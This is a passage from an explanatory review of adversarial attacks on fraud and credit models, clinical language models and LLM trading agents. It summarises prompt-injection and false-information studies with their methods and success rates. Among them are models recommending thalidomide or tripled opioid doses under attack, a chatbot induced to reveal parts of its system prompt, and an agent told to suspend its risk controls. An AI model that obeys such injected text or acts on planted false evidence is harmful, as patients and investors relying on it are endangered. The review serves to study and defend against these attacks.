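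*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, an earlier study by Sony researchers (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), went further by testing a live system. The team first attacked a model built from a dataset of 1,000 German loan applications, using the 82 test-set applications that the model had correctly rejected. Standard attacks failed on all 82 because they stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5, while the model's approval threshold was 0.192. With the right threshold, the attacks succeeded every time, even when the team barred changes to four fields, including age and credit history. In one case, changing only the recorded status of the applicant's checking account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

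The team then used a substitute model to prepare 44 altered frauds and submitted them to an undisclosed fraud-detection system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six, or 13.6 per cent. This evidence is valuable because few studies test a working system. With only 44 attempts, though, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 27 per cent. The observed rate is also far below the 100 per cent that the team achieved when it could query the model freely.

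### Attacks that use an account's history

Carminati and colleagues studied bank transfers, using real records from a large banking group with simulated frauds added. They assumed the attacker could train a substitute model on old bank records and see a month of past transfers through malware on the victim's device. The attacker chose the amount and time of each transfer, tested it on the substitute and submitted it only if it passed.

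Between 54 and 100 per cent of the €2,500 transfers got past the bank's detector, depending on which of six detectors the bank used. These rates overstate the attacker's success, because the attacker planned up to 20 transfers per victim and detecting any one of them exposed the attack. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, let 63 per cent of the transfers through but detected the attack on 93 per cent of the victims. Fewer, larger transfers worked better. With up to five transfers of €15,000 per victim, the random forest detected the attack on 68 per cent of victims, and the simulated takings rose from €0.65 million to €8.1 million. That sum includes transfers that got through after the detector had already caught another from the same account, so a bank that froze the account at the first alarm would lose less.

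A customer can also change a credit score by adding to their transaction history. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, used a substitute model to choose purchases for a client to make before the bank's model assessed their credit. Adding six purchases to an average history of 268 transactions changed the bank model's assessment for 56 per cent of clients, or 36 per cent when the substitute had a different design from the bank's model. The attack looks cheap, since the amount spent on the added purchase made little difference in a test on another dataset.

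However, these figures count any change of answer, including changes that would make a good client look like a bad risk. The purchases were also easy to spot because the attack kept choosing from a few types of shop. The team trained a second model to recognise the altered histories, and it was at least 99 per cent accurate.

### Learning from approvals and refusals

An attacker without a substitute model must learn by making real payments and seeing which ones the bank approves. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is harder than querying an image classifier. Stolen cards cost money, and the bank blocks some of them during the attack. An approval is also an unreliable signal, because an investigator may review the payment later and block the card. Each card has its own history, so a payment that passes on one may fail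 on another. The bank also keeps updating its model as customers' habits change.

Slow detection also helps the attacker. The bank may not learn that an approved payment was fraudulent until an investigator examines it or the cardholder complains. It cannot train its model on that fraud until then, so a successful pattern can keep working for a while.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly an attacker could learn under these conditions, but without the delays and model updates. The attacker's program sets the fields it controls, such as the amount, and earns a point for each approved payment, so it gradually shifts towards choices that earn points. It has no access to the detection model or, in the hardest tests, to the history of the card or payment terminal.

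In one of those tests, on simulated card payments, a neural network and a random forest each missed just under a fifth of the ordinary frauds in the test data. The attack got past the neural network in 80 per cent of the first 300 attempts and 97 per cent over 4,000 attempts. Against the random forest, the rates were only 24 and 28 per cent. The random forest did worse on real European card payments, where 64 per cent of 4,000 attempts passed even with half the fields hidden from the attacker and another quarter fixed. The fields in that dataset are anonymous, so the team chose at random which ones to hide or fix, and a real attacker might face a harder or an easier set.

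The 2023 paper left open how many cards an attacker would need to be a realistic threat. In the later simulation, every refusal also blocks the card, so the first 300 attempts on the neural network would use up about 60 cards, and the 4,000 attempts on the random forest nearly 2,900. A real attacker would probably need more, because the simulated bank answers immediately and never reverses an approval.

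### Evasion, gaming and ordinary fraud

Changing a loan application can change the risk that the model is trying to predict, whereas changing a few pixels in a scan does not affect whether the patient is ill. If a lender refuses someone a loan of 10,000 and that person asks for 6,000 instead, the risk score may fall because the smaller loan really is safer. Approving it need not be a mistake, even if the applicant chose the amount to get past the model. A false statement about income, by contrast, can lead the model to a wrong decision, and it is ordinary fraud whether the applicant calculated the figure or made it up.

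The experiments do not always separate these cases. Zeng and colleagues let their attacker change the loan amount as well as the stated income, but kept the original record of whether the borrower defaulted. Some of the 2,832 changed predictions may therefore be reasonable decisions about a different loan. Card fraud is less ambiguous because a payment on a stolen card is theft regardless of the amount.

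There is little evidence that criminals calculate their attacks on these models. Butler and colleagues report that fraudsters "poke" around a system for holes and that their orders can cluster just below the threshold at which Amazon investigates. That sounds like trial and error, although the paper illustrates the pattern with a sketch and does not publish the underlying data. *FRAUD-RLA* cites earlier research in which most fraudsters did not seem to adapt their first payment on a stolen card to the owner's habits.

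Simple methods may also be profitable enough for criminals who know which accounts to misuse. In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) used more than three million purchases from a real online shopping platform to predict which customers' accounts were easiest to misuse. Purchases calculated to evade their detector did so 92 to 98 per cent of the time. Targeting those accounts increased the takings from calculated purchases by 30 per cent and from randomly inserted purchases by 166 per cent.

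Still, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that calculated attacks do not happen. A bank can see that a payment was for 300 but not how the thief chose that amount, and it may never identify the most successful frauds.

The frequency of attacks matters because a model that resists them is often less accurate on ordinary cases. Raff and colleagues calculate that if all errors cost the same, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is the share of predictions under attack multiplied by the normal model's accuracy. For a model that is 95 per cent accurate and faces attacks on 1 per cent of its predictions, that is 0.95 percentage points. In the European card data used by Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, only 0.17 per cent of the original payments were fraudulent. Even if all of them were calculated attacks, the bank could give up only about 0.16 points. However, the assumption of equal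 costs is doubtful. Raff and colleagues note that a borrower approved by mistake may repay voluntarily or under a court order, whereas an attacker may already have moved the money to a country that will not help recover it.

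## Hidden instructions and false notes in clinical language models

A fraud model scores a fixed set of fields, so a bank can reject a record with an impossible value in any of them. A language model that answers patients' questions or drafts notes for doctors takes in free text, where almost any sentence is a valid input. These models are starting to receive more of the patient's file. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026).

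### How several sources become one text

Suppose a clinic runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines. For each question, the clinic's software builds the model's input in four steps.

1. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to follow the clinic's guidelines and send emergencies to hospital.
2. It adds the patient's question.
3. It adds parts of the patient record, which may include letters from other hospitals.
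4. It searches a library of guidelines and papers, and adds the passages that best match the question. This step is called retrieval.

The model receives all this as one sequence of text. If *s*, *q*, *r* and *d* are the system prompt, question, record and retrieved documents, the probability of an answer *y*, made up of the pieces *y*₁ to *yₙ*, is

*p(y | s, q, r, d)* = ∏ₜ *p(yₜ | s, q, r, d, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)*

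Any part of the input can affect any part of the answer, and nothing in the formula gives the system prompt *s* authority over the rest. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to prioritize the system prompt, but this is only a learned tendency, and an attacker may find text that overcomes it. A well-designed database avoids the problem by receiving commands and data separately, so it never runs a patient's surname as a command.

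Prompt injection exploits this weakness. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to bypass the model's safeguards with methods such as role-play or unusual phrasing, but one message can do both.

### Commands and false evidence

A patient might use direct prompt injection to get a drug that a doctor would refuse, which mainly endangers that patient. For indirect injection, the attacker first has to get instructions into a source that the system uses, such as a referral letter. This attack is more dangerous to people who trust the system's answer, because the patient and the doctor may both be unaware of the instructions.

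Some attacks don't fit either description well. A malicious browser extension can add hidden text to a patient's message after the patient sends it. The model receives the text as the patient's own words, although the patient is the victim.

Information injection works on clinical models as it does on trading agents. A forged guideline with a wrong dose can mislead a model that obeys all the operator's instructions, including one to follow the latest guidelines. Many medical experiments combine information injection with prompt injection or count the two together.

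### Simulated consultations

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), published in *JAMA Network Open*, Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot. They used 12 scenarios and three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). They ran every scenario on every model three times with an attack and three times without.

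Each conversation had six turns: a complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, a recommendation, a question about safety, and follow-up advice. The team's software added the malicious text to the patient's message at the third turn. An attack succeeded if the model gave an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. In seven scenarios, the added text used details of the patient's situation to promote red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone. In the other five, which involved more dangerous advice, the text cited invented research reviews or guidelines.

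The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, or 94.4 per cent. Without an attack, the models gave unsafe recommendations in four of 108. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite failed in every attack, and Claude 3 Haiku failed in 30 of 36. Each combination of model and scenario appears three times, so the 108 conversations are not independent tests, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

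The potential harm made little difference to the success rate. The attacks succeeded in all 27 moderate-harm conversations, and the paper gives rates of 93.3 per cent for high harm and 91.7 per cent for extremely high harm. The last two figures appear to be swapped. They are based on 45 and 36 conversations respectively, but the paper lists four high-harm scenarios and five extremely harmful ones, which at nine conversations each would give 36 and 45.

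The bad advice was still present at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4 per cent). The rate was 86.1 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 83.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 38.9 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku. The attack doesn't explain all of these cases. In the opioid scenarios, 50 per cent of the attacked conversations still contained the advice, but so did 27.8 per cent of the conversations without an attack, in a mild form.

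The most alarming scenario tested whether models would recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it in all six attempts, while Claude 3 Haiku refused in all three of its attempts. In October 2025 the team tried a refined attack on larger models, in which simulated malicious code in the browser added hidden instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in five of five runs each, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None of the three recommended it without the attack.

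Five runs of one scenario show that larger models from late 2025 could fail badly, but they give only a rough idea of how often. Five successful attacks out of five are compatible with a true rate of about 50 per cent. The attacker also needs a lot of access. Someone who controls a patient's browser could instead rewrite the chatbot's answer on the screen, and no improvement to the model would prevent that.

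### Instructions written on scans

An attacker can also put an instruction in an image. Unlike the pixel changes described earlier, this requires no calculation or substitute model. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and tissue slides. They asked each model to describe the image and tried to make it report no lesion by placing an instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in an image given to the model beforehand.

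| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate is roughly the increase in the share of lesions missed under attack. This is more informative than the total share missed under attack because it excludes cancers the model would have missed anyway. Even the best model missed about one cancer in six without an attack. However, every image contained a cancer, so a model that reported a lesion in every image would appear to resist attacks.

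In some tests, the team made the text very small or almost the same shade as its background, so that a person would probably overlook it. Hidden text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models, perhaps because they had trouble reading it. The share of missed lesions fell from 69 to 14 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and from 58 to 33 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An instruction in the previous image also did less harm overall.

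Telling the models to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent, but did not help the other three models. Adding a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer did not protect those three either.

The attack could start outside the hospital, because patients often bring scans from other clinics on a disc. Someone who handles the images there could add text without knowing which model the hospital uses. If the text were faint enough, the images would look normal to a busy reader. All four models date from 2024, so their miss rates can't be used as estimates for current models.

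### Made-up tests and diseases

A false detail can mislead a model even without an accompanying instruction. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, sign or disease, and gave them to six models. They counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. Across 5,400 outputs, failure rates ranged from 50 to 82 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt.

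The team then added a warning to the prompt. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from the hospital system whose researchers led the study, describes it as one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average failure rate fell from 66 to 44 per cent, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from 53 to 23 per cent. A senior author described the reduction as "nearly in half", but the average fell by a third and GPT-4o's rate by more than half. Setting the models to always give their most probable answer made no significant difference.

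The warning is easy to add and clearly worth having, but an attacker may succeed by trying several false details. If each attempt had a 23 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 54 per cent of the time.

The study's definition of failure covers very different mistakes. A model that explains an imaginary blood test has made an error, but the explanation may not affect treatment. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) criticises error rates of this kind because they give a fabricated citation the same weight as a fabricated protocol, which a clinician might follow.

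Security tests can reasonably put invented diseases in clinical notes, because they are meant to test intentional misrepresentation. In a test of ordinary reliability, the same method is open to fair criticism, since doctors don't normally put invented diseases in their notes. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of robustness tests, lists intentional misrepresentation as one way a test can depart from real conditions.

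A larger study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used more realistic documents. The researchers inserted one false recommendation into real hospital discharge summaries, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). One altered summary advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. AARC's *Don't Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You* (2026) reports that the team also tested health myths from Reddit and 300 scenarios written by doctors. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the study covered more than a million prompts and nine leading models, and found that models can repeat false claims in realistic hospital notes. A false sentence in a summary may therefore reach the next doctor through the model's answer, without any sign of its source.

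### Measuring severe harm

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) introduces the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, which grades how dangerous each answer is. Its 9,697 items are made from medical exam questions and questions about research papers. Of these, 1,226 are attacks (644 direct and 582 indirect). The rest are 2,734 ordinary questions and 5,737 borderline cases, many with symptoms or key details obscured. The published rates come from a test set with 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks, so one answer changes a model's rate for either type by about 1.5 percentage points.

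The direct attacks use methods such as false urgency or a claim to be a doctor with the authority to override safety rules. The indirect attacks place a false passage among the retrieved documents. The passage may exaggerate the evidence, hide a warning, raise a dose or cite a paper that doesn't exist. Most of these passages give the model false evidence rather than commands. The benchmark assumes that the system has already retrieved the false passage, so its results don't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get it there.

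A judge, itself a language model, gives each answer a severity from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical or catastrophic). An answer at level 2 could mislead someone, and one at level 3 could cause serious harm. The clinical harm event rate is the share of attacks that reach at least level *k*:

CHERₖ = (1/*N*) ∑ᵢ **1**[severityᵢ ≥ *k*]

*N* is the number of attacks, and the term in the sum is 1 if answer *i* reaches level *k* and 0 if it doesn't. The main measure uses *k* = 3. The benchmark's attack success rate uses the same formula with *k* = 2, so subtracting the harm rate from the success rate gives the share of attacks that caused exactly moderate harm.

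The main test covered 13 open models from the Qwen-2.5, Llama 3.1, Mixtral, MedGemma, Meditron, MMed-Llama and BioMistral families. In July 2026 the team added a smaller check of three more models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows results for five of the 16 models, tested without added defences.

| Model | Direct attacks: severe harm | Indirect attacks: moderate harm or worse | Indirect attacks: severe harm |
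|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| Meditron-70B | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 40.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.1% | 54.7% | 0.0% |

Indirect attacks had the same success rate against Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, 38 out of 64. But only one of the 38 successful attacks on Qwen produced a severe answer, compared with 24 of the 38 on Llama. A hospital that compared only success rates would consider the two models equally risky.

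Defences can mislead in the same way, because they can lower the number of successful attacks without reducing severe harm. When the team told Qwen-2.5-32B to give its system instructions priority over retrieved text, successful indirect attacks fell from 38 to 29, while severe answers rose from one to two. An increase of one means little, but the defence evidently reduced the moderate harms and not the severe ones.

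In one of the benchmark's own examples, an attack counts as successful even though the resulting answer seems unlikely to do a patient much harm. A false editor's note advises doctors to prefer directly observed treatment for tuberculosis to home visits and phone calls. Qwen-2.5-7B repeated the advice, and the benchmark labels its answer harmful. Qwen-2.5-72B flagged that the note contradicted the study it was attached to, but it also called directly observed treatment the gold standard.

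The other three defences use a 7-billion-parameter model to clean the input before it reaches the main model. One rewrites the user's question, another cleans the retrieved passages, and the third does both. Rewriting the question reduced the rate of severe harm from direct attacks on Llama-3.1-70B from 86.6 to 68.7 per cent. The combined defence reduced the rate from indirect attacks on Meditron-70B from 53.1 to 37.5 per cent, but it also raised that model's refusal rate on ordinary questions from 16.0 to 33.6 per cent. No defence brought the rate of severe harm from direct attacks below 50.7 per cent on any of the 13 models.

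Cleaning the input can also make a model's answers more harmful. In 14 cases, Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe answer to the original question but a harmful one after the rewriting, which had removed details of the patient's case and made the injected text more prominent.

### How far the automated judge can be trusted

Qwen-2.5-72B assigned the severity scores, although it also helped to build the benchmark and is one of the 13 models under test. In the main experiment, the scoring program could read only 72.8 per cent of Qwen's verdicts, and the team counted the rest as severe harm. This reduces the risk of calling a dangerous model safe, but it greatly inflates some harm rates.

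Meditron-7B, for instance, has a severe-harm rate of 98.5 per cent for direct attacks, or 66 of 67 answers. Other figures in the paper imply that the judge gave readable verdicts on only eight of the 67 and rated seven of them severe. The other 59 counted as severe by default. The problem is smaller for Qwen-2.5-72B, where the figures imply 57 readable verdicts, 34 of them severe.

Other judges gave very different results. For direct attacks without defences, the main judge rated 50.0 to 87.5 per cent of each model's answers as severe, counting only readable verdicts. With Qwen-2.5-32B as the judge, the range was 0 to 37.9 per cent, and with Mixtral-8x7B the share never exceeded 1.8 per cent. Two doctors agreed well with each other on a sample of answers, but as Lee, Jang and Choi acknowledge, this doesn't show that the automated judge agrees with doctors.

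Of GPT-5.5's answers to indirect attacks, the judge classed 81.2 per cent as refusals and 40.6 per cent as at least moderately harmful, so at least a fifth received both labels. A refusal can be harmful if it withholds urgent advice, but the published figures don't show whether that happened here.

The gap between success and severe harm is better supported than the rates themselves. The share of attacks causing exactly moderate harm was 24.6 to 47.5 percentage points higher for indirect attacks than for direct ones under all three scoring methods the team tried with the main judge. But 600 of the 644 direct attacks concerned emergencies, while 548 of the 582 indirect ones concerned guidelines and research evidence. A wrong answer about a possible stroke is more dangerous than one about a study's conclusions, so the type of question may explain much of the gap.

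### From an unsafe answer to a treated patient

None of these experiments involved a patient. The best-documented attack on a medical company's product concerns Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's direct approval. The state's pilot began around the start of 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived the laws that would have prevented the pilot.

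In January the security firm Mindgard attacked Doctronic's public chatbot. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) describes how the researchers got the chatbot to reveal parts of its system prompt and its knowledge cutoff date, then got it to accept false guidance supposedly issued after that date. The chatbot tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin and classed methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Mindgard said Doctronic twice closed its report of the problem, and that the flaws remained after the first closure.

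Doctronic replied that the Utah system works differently. It can renew only drugs that a patient already takes, from a list of 190 that excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin, and it can't change a dose. The system checks a state database for earlier prescriptions and a commercial one for drug interactions. Matt Pavelle, one of the company's chief executives, argued that an attacker might get the chatbot to promise a different prescription but could not make the system issue it.

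This is a strong reply to the OxyContin example, because the list applies regardless of what the chatbot writes. But a patient who gave false answers about symptoms might still get a renewal of a listed drug that had become unsafe for them. Also, the evidence for the safeguards comes from the company and the state. Mindgard did not test the Utah version, and its founder said the firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

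A Doctronic doctor told MedCity News that the company's physicians were closely reviewing the output of every patient interaction. Review can also fail. In the experiment described in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), physicians made harmful choices at 49 per cent of the targeted decisions when a model deliberately steered them, and 2 per cent when it helped them. By July, Utah's medical board wanted the pilot stopped, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. Neither Axios nor MedCity News mentions a patient who received a wrong prescription because of an attack.

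The most shocking answers in the simulations may not be the most likely to hurt someone. A pregnant woman whose chatbot recommends thalidomide still needs a prescription, so a doctor or pharmacist could stop her from getting the drug. Nobody has to approve a purchase of red ginseng, which the models in the *JAMA Network Open* study recommended to simulated patients with cancer or intestinal bleeding. Someone having a heart attack may also follow advice to stay at home immediately, without anyone's approval.

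A chatbot can give that advice without an attack. The first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, found that the service may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). A trial to measure the danger from prompt injection would have to count the additional emergencies that a service misses under attack and find out how many patients follow its advice.

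## False news, trading agents and banking assistants

A trading agent is a language model that reads market data and news and places orders to buy or sell. A doctor or pharmacist often has a chance to catch bad medical advice before it harms anyone, but a trading agent can act on a false report before its owner has seen it.

### What a trading agent reads and decides

*Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena's study from October 2026, describes a trading agent as a function *π* that turns market data *m* and text *x* into an order:

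*π(m, x)* = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

The market data include recent prices, trading volume and technical indicators, statistics that traders calculate from past prices to judge a trend. The text comes from news sites, social media and company information. The agent also receives a summary of its holdings and available money. The action is to buy, sell or hold. The last two outputs are the prices at which the broker should close the position to secure a gain or limit a loss.

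Private investors began connecting agents like this to real accounts in 2026. Robinhood, an American broker, opened its accounts to AI agents from other companies, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com launched their own services. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of 15 academic designs, reports that Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September. That figure doesn't show how many of the agents trade on news.

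An agent that trades on news has to treat it as evidence, and information injection exploits this. The attacker adds a false item *a* to the text and succeeds if *π(m, x + a)* differs from *π(m, x)*. An agent that sells after reading a fabricated report of an arrest has followed its rules correctly. A filter that examines only the text has little evidence that the report is false, because a true one could use the same words. A stricter filter would block more false reports but also more true ones, which would make the agent less useful.

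### False reports against injected instructions

Wang and Saxena built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They chose a fast, cheap model because news loses its trading value within minutes and a private investor would not want to pay for an expensive one at every decision. Their attacker could only post text in public.

The main test covered 15 American companies, including Apple, Tesla and ExxonMobil, on a single trading day. For each company, the researchers recorded the agent's decision without an attack. They then added one malicious item to the text and ran the agent ten times. Including follow-up tests, the study covers about 10,000 decisions. In 150 repeated runs without an attack, the action and quantity never changed, so random variation can't explain the results.

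| Malicious item | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false fact, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion from several apparent sources | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that sentiment has turned | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
| All injected instructions | 13.8% |

Two false reports, each about 30 words long, changed the decision for every company in every run. One was about a chief executive's arrest, and the other was about a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Repeated runs on the same company are not independent, so Wang and Saxena treat the 15 companies as the sample, which puts the true success rate between 78 and 100 per cent.

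The comparison between 62 and 14 per cent is somewhat unfair to injected instructions, because a quarter of those attacks tried to misuse the agent's tools and this agent had none. Excluding those attacks, injected instructions succeeded 16.2 per cent of the time. The researchers also used standard kinds of instructions and did not adapt them to the agent. The two categories overlap too, since the attack with one-sided evidence also told the agent to decide on that evidence alone. The result is strong evidence that an agent can resist standard injected instructions and still be easy to mislead, but weaker evidence that false information would work better than a carefully designed instruction.

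### Wording, timing and the agent's own plans

An attack's success could depend on what the agent was about to do. A fake indicator panel changed 91 per cent of decisions when the agent would otherwise have made no trade, but only 12 per cent when it was about to buy. The panel had little effect in the second case because it favoured buying, which the real indicators already supported. Specific false facts worked in both situations, with success rates of 69 and 100 per cent.

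When the agent already owned the shares, no attack changed its decision. Wang and Saxena do not count this as resistance, because the agent was going to sell anyway. The attacks' average success rate fell from 70 per cent when the agent was set to trade aggressively to 28 per cent when it was set to trade cautiously. The entire drop came from companies whose shares the agent would otherwise have left alone. For the two companies whose shares it was about to buy, 70 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

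Another test used 22 false reports based on events that move real share prices. Reports about regulators changed 67 per cent of decisions, while vague stories about momentum or decline changed 26 per cent. Good news worked better than bad news. A false report of strong earnings succeeded 71 per cent of the time, but one of weak earnings succeeded only 22 per cent of the time, probably because an agent that holds no shares has nothing to sell.

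In this test, the attack changed the decision in 543 of 990 runs (55 per cent). In 474 of those, the decision changed in the direction the attacker wanted, so the success rate under the stricter chosen-target rule is 48 per cent of all runs.

In the study, removing credibility cues (the named source or the signs of urgency) from the report of an arrest cut its success rate from 100 per cent to zero, although the claim stayed the same. Presenting the claim as unconfirmed reduced success by 60 to 80 per cent. If this holds generally, the agent responds to the style of a news report without checking whether it is true. But the researchers tested each wording of that report only five times, on one company. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a false article misled forecasting language models equally, whichever publisher it was attributed to. A larger test is needed to establish how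 such cues affect trading agents.

False reports that named a different company changed only 7 per cent of the agent's decisions, so an attacker has to write a separate post for each target. In a test on three companies, a single false report still succeeded every time when mixed with 240 other headlines, although these were general market news and none contradicted it.

### Larger models and groups of agents

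A more capable model might notice that a report conflicts with other evidence. Wang and Saxena tested this with five of their strongest attacks on five companies, three times each.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific false fact | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Vague change of sentiment | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several apparent sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
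| All five attacks | 65.3% | 44.0% | 45.0% |

The paper concludes that larger models stop the shallower attacks but not false facts. That fits GPT-4o, which could compare the fake indicators with the real ones, but not GPT-5, which resisted false facts better than GPT-4o and fake indicators much worse. Each figure in the middle three rows comes from only 15 runs, so the safest conclusion is that neither larger model was reliable.

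How the researchers presented the false item also affected the results. In most tests they put it after the real news and labelled it as adversarial. With the label, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every attack in a set of 12 strong reports. When the same reports appeared first in the feed as ordinary headlines, 46 per cent of them changed its decision. The rates for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite without the label were 60 to 72 per cent. The label and the position changed together, so either could be responsible, but a real attacker would not label a false report. None of these models was among the strongest available by December 2026.

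Dividing the decision among several agents is another possible defence. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements with a single agent, which changed its decision in 75 per cent of attacks under the same conditions.

- In a chain, a news analyst passes its report to a risk evaluator, which passes its own to a trader. The success rate was 28 per cent.
- In a star, three analysts report separately to an aggregator, which sends a summary to the trader. The rate was 9 per cent.
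- In a debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds and the trader reads the whole discussion. The rate was 74 per cent.

The false story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run of all three arrangements. In the star arrangement, it reached the trader as one hedged claim among other evidence. In the debate arrangement, the analysts came to agree through discussion, and the trader acted on what looked like three supporting opinions.

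An arrangement that rarely trades could also look safe, so the researchers rescored each one against the decisions it made without an attack. The rates rose to 31 per cent for the chain, 10 per cent for the star and 84 per cent for the debate. Only one of the eight companies in this test led to a trade without an attack, so the check is weak. The extra calls to the model also take time, so the agent may miss the price movement it was meant to trade on.

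### Other attackers and other measures

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested attackers with different powers against a trading system in which agents act as analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager. The system ran on GPT-4.1 and made decisions about Bitcoin and four large American companies on 61 trading days in early 2026. One attacker could only plant text on the web, and another could change the prompt of an agent inside the system.

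The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it produced the decision the attacker wanted, and left out days when the system would have made that decision anyway. When 10 per cent of the news articles were false, the attacker got a sale on 21.8 per cent of the remaining days and a purchase on 19.1 per cent. Hiding instructions in 10 per cent of social media posts worked slightly more often, at 29.8 per cent for sales and 24.0 per cent for purchases, but the difference from false news was not statistically significant.

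The large advantage of false news over injected instructions did not appear in this system. The stricter definition of success explains part of the lower rate for false news, but probably not all of it, since the directed rate in *Fake News, Real Crashes* was still 48 per cent. There were nine genuine articles for every false one, and several other agents could discount the false ones before the final decision. Adding false articles raised the success rate only up to a point, and when 80 per cent of the articles were false, the rate for purchases was 30.6 per cent.

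The attacker with inside access did much better. A message that told the risk manager to suspend its controls succeeded on 95.5 per cent of eligible days for sales and 98.9 per cent for purchases. The risk manager also made the final decision, so no later agent could correct it.

Na and colleagues also tested simpler systems with three analysts. When the analysts decided by majority vote, false news produced a sale on 0.7 per cent of eligible days but a purchase on 44.2 per cent. On 44.6 per cent of the eligible days for purchases, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so the misled analyst's vote was enough for a majority. When a single agent decided from all three reports, the rates were 5.6 per cent for sales and 23.6 per cent for purchases. This arrangement resembles Wang and Saxena's star but protected less dependably. On a second model, Qwen3-235B, the arrangements ranked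 differently again.

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, assumed a more powerful attacker, who in some tests could alter the agent's prompts, its record of past trades or the tools that supply its prices. Their fake-news test needed only control of the news and social media text, though the attacker replaced a coordinated series of stories instead of adding one post. They measured returns over a month of historical prices for about 100 shares. An agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 7.81 per cent without news, 11.59 per cent with genuine news and 5.26 per cent with fake news. An agent that followed a fixed procedure earned 5.83 per cent with fake news and never put more than a fifth of its money into one share. The paper describes this as close to the clean baseline, but its results table gives no clean run for this agent, so the attack's effect on its return is unclear.

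| Study | What the attacker can change | What the study measures | Result with false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Public posts | Any change in action or quantity | 61.7% of decisions changed |
| Na and colleagues | Web content, or one agent's prompt | A change to the attacker's chosen decision | 19.1% to 21.8% of eligible days |
| Yan and colleagues | News, and in other tests prompts, records or tools | Returns and risk over a month | Return of 5.26% instead of 11.59% |

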